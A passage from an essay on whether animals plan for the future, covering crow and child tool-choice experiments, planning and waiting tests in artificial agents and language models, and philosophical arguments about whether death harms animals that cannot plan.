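Gruber and colleagues call their results "conclusive evidence" that some crows can plan several moves ahead. The results do make model-based planning more plausible. A single ability to work out where each action leads would explain the results of all three experiments, whereas an explanation based on rules needs a different rule for each. Even a crow that used rules would have to remember what was in compartments it could no longer see, so it is quite believable that a crow in the later experiment remembered the platform next door.

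But these crows could begin each step as soon as they had finished the last, so they did not have to expect anything beyond the immediate results of their actions. Gruber and colleagues also say they do not know whether the crows represented the whole sequence or only the main decision points, or whether the crows drew on memories of particular events.

### Children given the same kind of choice

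The crow experiment was hard partly because more than one tool had been useful before, which is not the case in most spoon tests for children. In the 2011 sticker box experiment, for example, only one of the four keys fitted. Four-year-olds did better than three-year-olds in that experiment, but *Children’s capacity to remember a novel problem* reports that both ages could solve the task when there was no delay, so the younger children's trouble was not with the puzzle itself.

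Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function*, gave a version of the crow test to 87 children aged three to five. The children earned stickers by using a pencil with the tube, a stone with the platform and a paperclip with the dispenser. They practised the delayed sequence with the platform. In the test, they saw the tube or the dispenser and later chose between the pencil and the paperclip, which had earned them stickers equally often. Each child had one trial with each device, and the four- and five-year-olds did better than the three-year-olds.

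In another experiment, the age was slightly higher. According to the University of St Andrews' *Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?*, Dickerson, Ainge and Seed offered children two objects that had both been valuable, only one of which would solve the problem. This was meant to stop children from passing by association. Children aged five to seven passed, but four-year-olds chose at random. Boeckle and colleagues note that the children who failed could still remember which problem they had seen.

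This suggests that the child must both remember the problem and use that memory when choosing, as the successful crows appear to have done. The comparison doesn't show that these crows plan better than four-year-old children, because the crows had more practice and more test trials. They had taken 20 to 25 trials to learn the delayed sequence, in addition to weeks or months of experience with tools, and they had ten test trials. Miller and colleagues gave each child two practice runs of the sequence and two test trials.

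Children also do worse when nobody prompts them. Atance and colleagues report that once the children in Dickerson's experiment had brought their object back to the problem, only 9% to 37% of three- to six-year-olds used it without being told to, compared with 70% of seven-year-olds. Some may have been waiting for permission. In another study, 14% of children aged three to five picked up a bag of things they would need without a prompt, but 75% did so when the experimenter asked what they should bring. The crows carried their tools back without being asked, but they had been through the same routine many times. They might have done much worse if they had been left to find a tool themselves instead of being shown five objects.

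Atance and colleagues propose a test of this kind for children. The child would learn which box held a key and other objects, find a locked box in another room, and then have a chance to fetch the key before going back to the locked box. They expect children to start fetching the key without prompting at about six or seven. An unprompted search would be better evidence that the child had thought of the problem herself, although a child or crow could also have a habit of looking for tools before going back.

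### A test that a rule would fail

A change in circumstances tends to reveal whether an animal is following a fixed rule. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, in *Instinct vs. Insight*, describe two dolphins that learned to drop a weight into a box and then poke a stick inside before a door closed about 15 seconds later. When the experimenters moved the stick more than 80 feet away, the dolphins still dropped the weight first and could not get back with the stick in time. Fetching the stick first would have solved the problem, but they gave up instead. Dolphins may still be able to plan in other situations.

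An experiment on crows could make similar changes. In each case below, the crow sees the platform baited with meat, then chooses from the usual objects. The table gives the choice we should expect from a crow that follows the rule "after the platform, take a stone", one that knows only the current situation, and one that also knows what the situation will be when the door opens.

| What happens before the crow chooses | Follows the rule | Knows only the present | Looks ahead |
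|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter smashes the platform in front of it | Stone | Apple | Apple |
| It loses its taste for meat somewhere else | Stone | Apple | Apple |
| It hears a bell that means a dispenser will replace the platform just before the door opens | Stone | Stone | Hook |

Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the device. A crow that then switched to the apple would not be following the simple rule, provided it had never learned to ignore stones after seeing something broken. The second change is an outcome devaluation test, and a crow that passed it would be choosing the stone to get the meat. The experimenters would also need to check that the crow sometimes takes the apple when no tool is useful, since the crows in the original study never did.

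The bell is the only one of these changes that separates the future from the present. On days when there are no tools to choose from, the crows would have to learn what the bell means, so that taking a hook after hearing it never earns them a reward. The experimenters would have to mix up the order of the trials, make the stone and the hook equally valuable beforehand, and count only each crow's first choice after the bell, so they would need many more than four birds. Another laboratory should repeat the experiment.

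If most of the crows took the hook, the bell might merely have reminded them of the dispenser. They might instead have expected the dispenser to be next door when the door opened, although only the platform was there when they chose. That expectation would be a belief about a later time, even if they had formed it by association.

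## Artificial agents given waiting and planning tasks

If a crow took the hook after hearing the bell, people could still disagree about why, because nobody knows everything the crow has learned or can read its expectations from its brain. Artificial agents are useful test cases because, in a simple game, researchers choose the rewards that train the agent and can read and change the numbers inside the trained program. They can then check whether the mechanism an observer would infer from the behaviour is the one that produces it.

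### Learning to pick flowers too early

In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) used a standard model-free method to train five neural networks on a computer game that rewards patience. Seeds worth nothing slowly grow into flowers worth ten points, so the best strategy is to let each flower reach its full value before picking it.

The agent's score rose at first and then dropped. Early in training, the agent was slow to reach the flowers, so they had grown more valuable by the time it picked them. An observer who saw only that stage might have thought it was waiting on purpose. Once it had learned where the flowers were, it found a circuit through all of them and completed it faster and faster, until the flowers had no time to grow.

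Bontrager and colleagues also tested six planning programs, which could try out moves in a simulation of the game but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each move. The trained agent averaged 229 points. The best planner averaged 605, four others averaged between 299 and 393, and the last, which searched greedily, averaged about 7. A planner can therefore be much less patient than a simple learner if it doesn't look far enough ahead.

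In another of their games, the agent could pay three points to a banker, who disappeared and came back 30 steps later with five. All five trained agents learned to pay him, run to the far corner of the board, wait there, and run back when he reappeared. They could have reinvested sooner if they had waited beside him. The run to the corner took about as long as his absence, and Bontrager and colleagues think the agents had learned that paying him and then touching the far corner led to a reward. The agents seem to have produced their own cue by running to the corner, whereas Cronin's pigeons needed a coloured light to bridge a delay. The agents never learned to use two other bankers, who took 60 and 90 steps to return.

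Researchers have also built waiting tests into simulated worlds modelled on animal experiments. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) describes one for a simulated four-legged animal. A small piece of green food lies in front of it, and a larger piece of yellow food sits on a pillar that slowly sinks to the ground. Eating the green food ends the trial, so the agent has to wait for the yellow food and eat it first. The paper reports no results for this task. In a competition based on an earlier environment, Animal-AI, even the best programs did much worse than a human child on most types of task.

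An agent that passed the pillar test might only have learned to leave green food alone while yellow food is in view. It also receives a tiny reward for every step of the trial, which gives it a small incentive to wait whether or not better food is coming.

### Language models offered a marshmallow

More recent tests use language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave eight of them a version of the marshmallow test. They told each model that it had one marshmallow, could eat it at any time, and would receive two if it waited 20 minutes. At each of 20 steps, it had to answer either "I eat the marshmallow", which earned one point and ended the run, or "I wait". Waiting to the end earned two points.

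The eight models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Most are small or fairly old, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. The researchers varied whether the model was shown what others had chosen, whether it had to generate questions for itself before answering, and which character it was told to play. The character was a child, an adult or an older person, and craved the marshmallow, liked it or was neutral about it.

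The same team ran a companion benchmark on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, reported in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026). The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of eating at a given step, among runs that had reached that step. A ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
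|---|---|---|
| Runs | 84,540 | 19,200 |
| Waited to the end | 82.4% | 75.9% |
| Ate at the first opportunity | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| Odds ratio, child compared with adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Odds ratio, older person compared with adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Odds ratio, neutral compared with craving | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Odds ratio, had to ask itself questions compared with could | 1.10 | 1.42 |

When the researchers removed both the age and the craving from the instructions, nearly every run lasted to the end.

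These results are harder to interpret because the models had already encountered the marshmallow test in the human writing they learned from. Popular accounts of the test usually favour the child who waits. The benchmark's instructions mention one marshmallow now and two later, which makes the test easy to recognise. A model could therefore answer "I wait" because it is repeating the choice those accounts favour.

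The effect of the characters fits this explanation. A model playing a child who craves sweets may eat the marshmallow because people write about such children that way. The reasons the models gave also seem borrowed from human writing. Among runs that ended in the first few steps, 43% of the explanations were about impulse or craving. Among those that ended late, 16% were about impulse or craving and about 20% were about fatigue or boredom, even though the minutes passed only in the wording of the messages. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely reproduced the way people describe self-control, but add that the structure of the task may also have made talk of fatigue more natural near the end.

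The familiar marshmallow story plays the same role here as the ravens' 35 rewarded exchanges with the bottle cap, because in both cases something the subject learned earlier already favours the right answer. The models could still have used the rewards to decide. The instructions state what waiting will bring, much as an adult tells a child, and a model could have compared two marshmallows with one. But a model could also answer "I wait" by completing a well-known story, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these two explanations.

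A better marshmallow test for a model would make waiting the wrong choice. The model might be offered two marshmallows now or one later, or learn halfway through that the second marshmallow is gone. Schnell and colleagues similarly showed cuttlefish a shrimp that would never become available.

### Patience without attention to time

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard questionnaire about smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. The models discounted later payments less than people do. In the formula V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value of an amount A received after a delay D, k was about 0.013 for people and three to eight times lower for the models. If the delay is in days, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now with a k of 0.013 and about $92 with a k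 of 0.003.

By this measure, the models are more patient than people. But a low k could also mean that a model barely takes the delay into account. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models choose more consistently when they reason in writing before answering. Even so, the researchers list the models' limited representation of how money loses value as one way they still differ from people.

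Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models use information about time sensibly. They wrote 960 questions offering either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some questions included a deadline. If the money has to arrive within three years, for example, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, however patient the investor is.

With deadlines of one to five years, a small model called Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment about half the time. Its choices depended heavily on the order in which the options appeared, so the near-even split didn't reflect indecision. Of the 30 models tested, only some commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple two-way rule, perhaps "if there is a deadline, take the earlier payment", which stopped working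 at longer deadlines. If the researchers had used only short deadlines, these smaller models would have appeared to understand the problem.

Researchers can also change the numbers inside a language model while it is choosing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern associated with long-term answers to a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes a similar method for choices between some money now and more money later, a task that the researchers had not used to find the pattern.

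This is evidence that something inside the model related to time affects its choices. It may not be a plan, since a general tendency to prefer answers that sound long-term would have the same effect. Evidence of a plan would have to include the particular steps the agent is going to take.

### Plans in a network that nobody built to plan

Researchers have found this kind of evidence in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained the network by a model-free method, without giving it a simulation of the game or a procedure for searching through possible moves. The network earned one point for pushing a box onto a target and ten for finishing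 the level. It lost one point for pushing a box off a target and a hundredth of a point for every step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They first looked for information about future actions inside the network, which has three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the player would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted where the player would go.

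In the middle layer, probes that used the network's activations for a square and its neighbours scored about 0.93 out of 1 for each direction a box could move. Probes that used only the contents of those squares scored about 0.4. The network therefore contained a good deal of information about its later moves that was not visible on those squares.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious route that would not work, then switched to a longer one that would. When the researchers held the player still for the first five steps of a level while the network kept computing, the arrows became better predictions of what the player would eventually do.

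Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows influenced the player or were only a by-product by altering them. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. Using the patterns that the probes had learned, they changed the network's numbers to mark the squares on the short path as ones the player would never step on, and the first square of the long path as the one it would step on next. The player then took the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they had changed. Random patterns of the same size had this effect about 30% of the time.

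In another 200 levels, they tried to make the player push a box along the longer of two routes. This worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. The arrows elsewhere on the board also changed to fit the new route.

Marking the whole short path as "never" might force a detour without any planning, as a wall across the path would. When the researchers left out this marking, they succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the player's own path than for the boxes. The box result is therefore the better evidence that they had altered a plan, even though its success rate was lower.

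A third set of 200 levels amounts to a test of delay of gratification. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, so the player has to push that box out of the way first. The network solved none of these levels when it could move straight away, but it solved the great majority when the researchers held the player still for a few steps at the start. They could also get it to solve such levels without the pause by adding the pattern for stepping into the corridor later.

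Without any further training, the network could find the better solution if it had time to finish working it out. The first result alone would have wrongly suggested that it could consider only the nearest reward. Some animals and children that take the smaller reward may similarly fail because they haven't finished working out the better choice.

### Reward training and planning

The Sokoban network and the simple learner in the fruit example both learned from rewards, but they ended up with different mechanisms. The simple learner only stores values. The network has many adjustable connections and does three rounds of computation before every step, and training led it to use these to work out a route for each new level. Its training was "model-free", but that doesn't determine what it learned to do.

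Even if an ape or raven learned to choose the right tool through rewards, as in Lind's simulations, it might have learned to plan, since rewards can strengthen a way of working out what to do as well as a fixed response. Evidence that an animal learned a task by association is therefore not evidence that it performs the task without thinking ahead.

The comparison is limited because the network had 250 million steps of practice and the ravens had a few dozen trials. If the ravens can plan, they probably gained the ability through evolution or experience outside the experiment. The network's layers also match the game's grid square by square, which probably made routes easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is unknown whether agents in general can learn to plan this way. Their evidence that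 the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples and is weaker than their evidence that the plans affect its behaviour.

The network would also fail an outcome devaluation test. Its only input is a description of the board, so if an experimenter made the targets worthless, it would keep pushing boxes onto them until someone retrained it, even though it can plan new ways to get the boxes there. Likewise, an animal that keeps waiting for fruit it no longer wants may be pursuing the fruit out of habit while still planning how to get it.

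The network's plans contain surprisingly little about time. Bush and colleagues tried to predict which move it would make one, two and up to ten steps later, and their predictions from the network's internal numbers were only slightly better than those from the board alone. The arrows show that a box will leave a square to the left, but not when. But premise 3 of the argument from waiting doesn't require representing when the reward will come, and a route that ends with a box on its target comes close to representing the later reward.

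## From planning to the harm of being killed

A cow that gets past several locks to reach a tub of feed also seems to be working toward a later reward. In *Bovine Prospection, the Mesocorticolimbic Pathways, and Neuroethics*, Comstock (2019) uses one such cow to ask whether cattle can look forward to a future that slaughter takes from them.

In an online video, the cow, whom Comstock calls Betsy, stands at a trough with her neck in a stanchion, a frame that locks a cow in place. A young man pours out grain for several cows, then throws the tub in front of one two stalls away from Betsy. She stretches towards it but can't reach. She unlocks her own stanchion with a horn, backs out, leans over her neighbour's neck and opens the neighbour's lock with her tongue. The neighbour leaves. Betsy frees the next cow the same way, takes its place and pulls the tub towards herself.

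Comstock considers three accounts of what the cow is thinking as the food arrives. She might be telling herself a story in which the young man always favours another cow and she is about to put a stop to it. She might have only a desire for feed and some simple beliefs about how to get it. Or her mind might be blank, with each movement triggered by what she sees. Comstock defends the second account, which he calls intuitive prospection. He uses "prospection" for any mental state directed at the future, and he distinguishes four kinds.

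| Kind of prospection | What it involves | Comstock's example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconscious | Moving towards a goal without feeling anything | A distracted driver steers around a lorry |
| Intuitive | Wanting a result and acting to get it, without attending to the steps | Walking to the fridge for a raspberry |
| Deliberative | Consciously thinking about the future and planning the steps | Reflecting that climate change may shorten the lives of children born next century |
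| Autobiographical | Deliberating about the future with oneself as a character in a story | Planning to buy the berries one's mother likes best |

Comstock rejects the story because nothing Betsy does suggests that she thinks about her own mind or anyone else's. He also agrees that a cow needs no beliefs to eat what is in front of her. But he thinks an automatic response to being unable to reach the tub would be to push harder against the stanchion. Betsy instead stops pushing, looks around and opens a lock. He thinks this requires beliefs such as "if head is used, this lock opens", and the self-control to hold back while she acts on them.

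This is a reasonable guess about Betsy, but one video clip can't establish it. The clip doesn't show how she learned to open locks. If she had escaped many times before, each open lock could have become a conditioned reinforcer, and she could be carrying out a learned sequence. Comstock also argues that we can explain her behaviour by telling a connected story about it, even if she couldn't tell it herself, but we could tell an equally connected story about a wasp stocking its nest.

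He defines intuitive prospection as automatic, yet his argument depends on Betsy stopping, turning her attention to the problem and calculating, which sounds more like deliberative prospection. If his description of her is right, he may be understating her ability by calling it intuitive.

In humans and rats, one dopamine pathway supports quick responses to easy rewards, and another, which reaches the frontal cortex, supports working harder for a larger reward. Comstock expects cows to have both, but he knows of no brain-imaging studies of cows. Even if cows do have both, the second pathway could make a cow willing to work for food without making her think about the future.

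Comstock cares about the answer because, on a common view, a being can have a right to something only if it has an interest in that thing. He compares Betsy with Brooke Greenberg, who died at 20 with the cognitive development of a baby under a year old. She never spoke, but Comstock describes her pushing herself along a school corridor in a walker towards the people waiting for her. He sees no morally relevant difference between the way she looked forward and the way some cows do. He concludes that we can't deny calves a right to life on the grounds that they are unable to take an interest in the future, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they have this right.

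### From desires about the future to the harm of death

Philosophers who think that death harms animals little or not at all usually rely on an argument like this one.

1. Death harms a being in so far as it frustrates its desires or projects about the future, or cuts its psychological ties to its later self.
2. A being has such desires, projects or ties only if it can think about its own future.
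3. Planning behaviour shows whether it can.
4. So death does not harm an animal that cannot plan, or harms it less than it would harm a typical adult human.

Boyle (2026), in *Mental Time Travel and the Harm of Death*, lists the connections to the future that animals are supposed to lack: knowledge of it, a desire to see it, projects that extend into it, and psychological ties to one's later self. A related conference abstract, *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* (2026), summarises and criticises four philosophers' versions of the argument. The European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's programme (ESPP, 2026) credits the abstract to Alexandria Boyle and Eva Read.

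The four versions require different things to be true of the animal, so the same experiment can be highly relevant to one and barely relevant to another.

### Singer's persons

In *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) uses "person" for any rational and self-aware being, whatever its species. Someone who sees herself as existing over time can have wishes about her future, such as to graduate or to go to a birthday party. Preference utilitarianism, the theory Singer applies here, says that it is wrong to act against a being's preferences unless other preferences outweigh them. Killing a person frustrates many of her most important preferences and may make years of her efforts pointless. A fish struggling on a hook wants the pain or fear to stop, but Singer does not think this shows that it would prefer living to not living.

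His argument therefore works only if the animal has a preference about its own future. Believing that green fruit will ripen is not enough, since an animal could believe that without thinking about itself.

Such preferences also affect whether one animal can make up for the loss of another. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, an extract from the same book, discusses the claim that we may painlessly kill a happy animal if an equally happy one takes its place. He thinks this could be true of animals that are conscious but have no desires beyond their next sleep. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a utilitarian should also be willing to make up for a person's frustrated preferences by creating new ones and satisfying those. Singer replies that creating a preference and then satisfying it is not a gain in itself, just as we gain nothing by making ourselves thirsty because there is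 plenty of water.

Singer admits that this reply has a problem. If every new preference counts against a life until it is satisfied, even an excellent life leaves a few preferences unsatisfied, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid this, he adds a kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, but he has no clear way to weigh the two kinds against each other. So even proof that apes have desires about the future would not settle whether a new ape could make up for the death of another.

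### Figan and the banana

One of Singer's main examples of planning comes from Jane Goodall, who studied wild chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. She had hidden bananas in a tree to bring the animals closer. A young male called Figan noticed one that the others had missed, but Goliath, who outranked him, was resting directly underneath. Figan glanced from the banana to Goliath, then went and sat on the other side of a tent, where he couldn't see the fruit. Fifteen minutes later Goliath left, and Figan went straight over and took the banana. Goodall thought he had moved away partly so that his glances would not reveal the fruit to Goliath.

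The story is good evidence that Figan remembered the banana for a quarter of an hour, but weaker evidence that he was thinking about a later time. He could have moved off without predicting that Goliath would leave, and gone back when he noticed Goliath had gone. If he had often lost food after staring at it near a higher-ranking male, he could have learned to look away and keep his distance. Moving out of sight might also have made the banana easier to resist. Goodall describes a single occasion, so we cannot tell how often Figan walked away from food without a plan to return. He presumably wanted the banana throughout, so the story is not evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

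Singer adds that pigs have behaved similarly in controlled experiments. A pig that knows where food is will not go there while she is being followed by a heavier pig that does not know where it is. These experiments make it less likely that Figan's behaviour was a fluke, but Singer says that the pig learns to behave this way, which is what critics who doubt that animals plan would expect.

Singer's other evidence is mixed. Hens could peck one key to feed for three seconds after a two-second wait, or another to feed for 22 seconds after a six-second wait, and they preferred the longer feed. Singer takes this as a sign that they can envisage the near future. But the longer feed lasted more than seven times as long for only three times the wait, so under the usual discounting formula a hen should choose it however impatient she is. He also finds it difficult to explain why scrub-jays stored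 the kind of food they had just eaten unless they anticipated their later desires, but they may only have remembered an earlier reward for storing it.

Figan's behaviour may support Singer's moral conclusion even if it was not planning. If someone had killed Figan while he sat behind the tent, he would never have got the banana he wanted. Nulty (2026), in *Temporal Integration and the Basis of Moral Equality*, groups Figan's interest in the banana with a person's wish to retire somewhere tropical, because neither can be fulfilled unless the individual who has it stays alive. A wish that one's great-grandchildren will have good lives is different, since it can be fulfilled after one's death.

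Nulty gives more weight to wishes through which people shape who they become, such as a professor's wish to finish a book. Because some people have fewer such wishes, Nulty concludes that people do not all have equal moral status. Most of us would reject that conclusion. Anyone who says that a cow's death matters less because her plans are less ambitious has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people with modest plans.

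Singer treats the harm of killing as a matter of degree. He accepts the philosopher Roger Scruton's point that a cow does not hope to achieve anything, however long she lives, and that even apes who use sign language do not mention distant plans. But he thinks we should give an animal the benefit of the doubt if it might be a person, just as a hunter should not shoot at something moving in the bushes that might be another hunter.

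### Belshaw, McMahan and Nussbaum

According to Boyle and Read, Christopher Belshaw holds the stricter view that death can harm only those who have desires about the future, and that animals have none because they are unaware that they will exist in it. Bower and Fischer (2017) explain in *Categorical Desires and the Badness of Animal Death* that if killing an animal does it no harm, it is hard to see how killing it could be wrong in itself.

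The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "categorical desire" for a desire that gives someone a reason to go on living, as the desire to see one's children grow up might. Wanting lunch is usually a conditional desire, since most people want lunch if they will be alive at lunchtime but do not want to stay alive in order to have it. An essay in The Philosopher denies that most animals have any concern for the future, and concludes that their death isn't bad "in a way that matters", meaning a way that gives us reason to prevent it for their sake.

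None of the planning experiments tests for a categorical desire. A jay that stores nuts for tomorrow may want food if it is alive tomorrow, without wanting to live until tomorrow so that it can eat them. If Belshaw's argument depends on categorical desires, an animal's success on a spoon test would do little to refute it. But packing sandwiches doesn't show that a person has a categorical desire either, so the lack of evidence from such tests is not a good reason to think that animals have none.

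In Daily Philosophy's *Still Against Veganism*, Belshaw also considers what would follow if he were wrong. He would then have a reason to swerve to avoid a rabbit in the road, but the risk of an accident would be a reason not to. This is a fair point about the rabbit, but a farmer deciding whether to slaughter a healthy lamb would not usually be in danger if he spared it.

Jeff McMahan's version does not strictly require a desire. As Boyle and Read summarise it, death harms an individual to the extent that the individual has a "time-relative interest" in continuing to live, which depends on how strongly it is psychologically connected to its future self. McMahan thinks animals are much less connected to their future selves than we are because they are worse at mental time travel.

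Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman and a cow would each have had ten more years, all equally good. If we multiply the value of those years by 0.8 for the woman's connection to her later self and by 0.2 for the cow's, the woman loses the equivalent of eight years and the cow loses two, so the cow's death is less bad than the woman's but still bad for the cow.

There is no agreed way to measure these connections. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed counting the direct links between a person at different times, while Nulty argues that what the links are about also matters. Memory should presumably count. A jay that returns in the morning to nuts it hid the night before is linked to its earlier self, even if it wasn't thinking about the morning when it hid them. So an experiment on planning measures only some of the connections that matter to McMahan.

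In Boyle and Read's summary, Martha Nussbaum thinks death is harmful when it interrupts a project that extends over time, because it makes what the individual has put into the project futile. She believes that having such projects involves mental time travel, and that all mammals and birds are capable of it but fish probably are not.

Suppose a tayra hides a green plantain in a tree, and someone shoots the tayra before the fruit ripens. Its effort is wasted, whatever it was thinking when it hid the fruit. But a wasp's effort is also wasted if it dies before it finishes stocking its nest, and few people would say that the wasp had a project in the sense that matters. Nussbaum's argument therefore depends on the animal having some kind of aim. An intention to eat the plantain when it is soft would seem to be enough, and the tayra could have that intention without picturing the meal.

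### Losing a future one never thought about

The most direct reply to all four arguments is that death can be bad for an animal because the animal loses what it would otherwise have had. The Prindle Institute gives the example of a woman who dies instantly in an explosion at 40 and would otherwise have had 40 more good years. She feels no pain or distress, but her life contains less good than it would have. This deprivation account of the harm of death doesn't require the victim to have thought about the years she loses, so it also applies to a healthy cow with good years ahead of her.

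Singer accepts something close to this for hedonistic utilitarians, who judge actions by how much pleasure and pain they produce. They can object to killing any being that would have had a happy future, whether or not it is a person. Comstock's explanation of interests also supports the reply. He says that children in Flint, Michigan, have an interest in lead-free water because they need it to develop healthily. A baby has that interest without knowing about lead. If needing something can give a child an interest in it, a calf may have an interest in living even if it takes no interest in the future.

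The essay in The Philosopher objects that the deprivation account makes the death of a healthy fetus the worst death, since a fetus has the most years to lose. Many people find this hard to believe. One could accept it anyway, or agree with McMahan that lost years count for less when the victim has weak ties to its later self. On McMahan's view, an animal's death is less harmful, but it is still a harm unless the animal has no such ties at all. Anyone who claims that a cow loses nothing important by dying needs a requirement as strict as Belshaw's, and has to explain why a future that would have been good for the cow counts for nothing just because she never thought about it.

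Many people think that we have strong reasons not to be cruel to animals but no comparably strong reason not to kill them painlessly in the prime of life. Harman (2011) finds this combination of views deeply puzzling and argues against it in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*. If an animal's welfare matters enough to make hurting it seriously wrong, we need an explanation of why taking away all its future welfare would matter so much less.

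In *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, Wilcox (2020) also tries to justify protecting animals' lives without requiring that they be able to plan. He argues that a being capable of pleasure must have desires, that desires combined with beliefs or something like them give it reasons to act, and that any being that acts for reasons has moral status. He concludes that we have obligations to all sentient animals concerning their continued existence, though these may be weaker than our obligations to people. The first steps are plausible, but it is harder to show from them that an animal has an interest in a long life, because it can satisfy some desires, such as a desire to taste a cherry, in a few seconds.

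### Whether the argument needs mental time travel

Boyle and Read's first criticism is that nobody can confidently say whether any given non-human animal has mental time travel. The experiments on jays, apes, ravens and crows support this. None of the successes shows that an animal imagined a particular future event, and many of the failures can be explained by something other than a lack of mental time travel.

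Singer and Nussbaum respond to the uncertainty by recommending caution, but Boyle and Read think this is less straightforward than it looks. If many species have mental time travel, it probably works differently and serves different functions in different species. The more widely we attribute it, the less confident we should be that it gives any particular animal desires about its future, long-term projects or a close connection to its later self, which were the reasons for thinking that it mattered.

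This weakens the case for caution but doesn't seem to defeat it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that pigs have mental time travel and, if they do, a 20% chance that it gives them desires about the future. The chance that pigs have such desires by this route is then 10%. A hunter who thinks there is a 10% chance that a movement in the bushes is a person still should not shoot.

Boyle and Read also criticise the arguments for applying an inflated standard of human thought, a mistake that Buckner calls anthropofabulation. People can want things for the future, work on projects and have ties to their later selves without imagining particular scenes, so an animal that can't imagine tomorrow might do so too. Boyle and Read describe the evidence that animals do these things as "sparse but suggestive", and conclude that we should take seriously the possibility that many animals are worse off for dying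 early.

The amnesic patients who can't say what might happen tomorrow are a good reason to agree with Boyle and Read about people. If death could harm only someone capable of mental time travel, painlessly killing such a patient wouldn't harm them, and almost nobody believes that. Anyone who replies that these patients still have general wishes about their lives, or that they would lose good years, gives up the claim that the harm depends on mental time travel.

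A commentator on Singer's *Taking Life* makes a similar point about simple desires. A cow that sets off towards greener grass has an interest in reaching it, and killing her on the way prevents that. The commentator infers that any interest that lasts over time gives an animal an interest in living, even if it has no concept of life or death. The argument applies to Betsy while she is opening the locks, and to Figan behind the tent.

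Supporters of Belshaw could reply that such interests are too brief to matter much. Betsy's desire for the tub lasts perhaps 20 seconds, and a farmer could avoid frustrating it by waiting until she had eaten or by killing her in her sleep. But people don't actively want anything in dreamless sleep either. This is partly why the philosopher Michael Tooley links rights to the capacity for certain desires. He argues that only beings able to conceive of themselves as lasting through time have a right to life. If a sleeping woman's wishes still count, so might any lasting attachment a sleeping cow has to her calf. Observing how cows behave when separated from their calves would tell us more about such attachments than a spoon test.

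### What follows from failing a planning test

Singer points out that a dog that fails to recognise itself in a mirror may still be self-aware, because dogs rely more on smell than on sight. Similarly, an animal that can plan may still fail a planning test because it can't resist the food in front of it, forgets the problem, distrusts the experimenter or hasn't worked out what the tool is for.

How strongly a failed test counts against an animal having desires about the future depends on how often animals with such desires would pass it. Suppose that 40% of species with these desires would pass a certain test, and that 5% of species without them would pass out of habit. If we start with a 50% probability that a species has these desires, a failure lowers it to about 39%. Several failures on very different tests would lower it further. But if every test requires the animal to resist food,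 trouble resisting food could explain all the failures, and repeating the tests would add little evidence.

Even strong evidence that an animal cannot plan would leave other reasons to think that death is bad for it. It might want something that takes time to get, or have good years ahead of it. Four-year-old children chose at random between two useful objects in Dickerson's planning test, but that doesn't show that a four-year-old has no interest in living. Similarly, the rats' failure in the thirst experiment doesn't show whether another year of life would be good for a rat.
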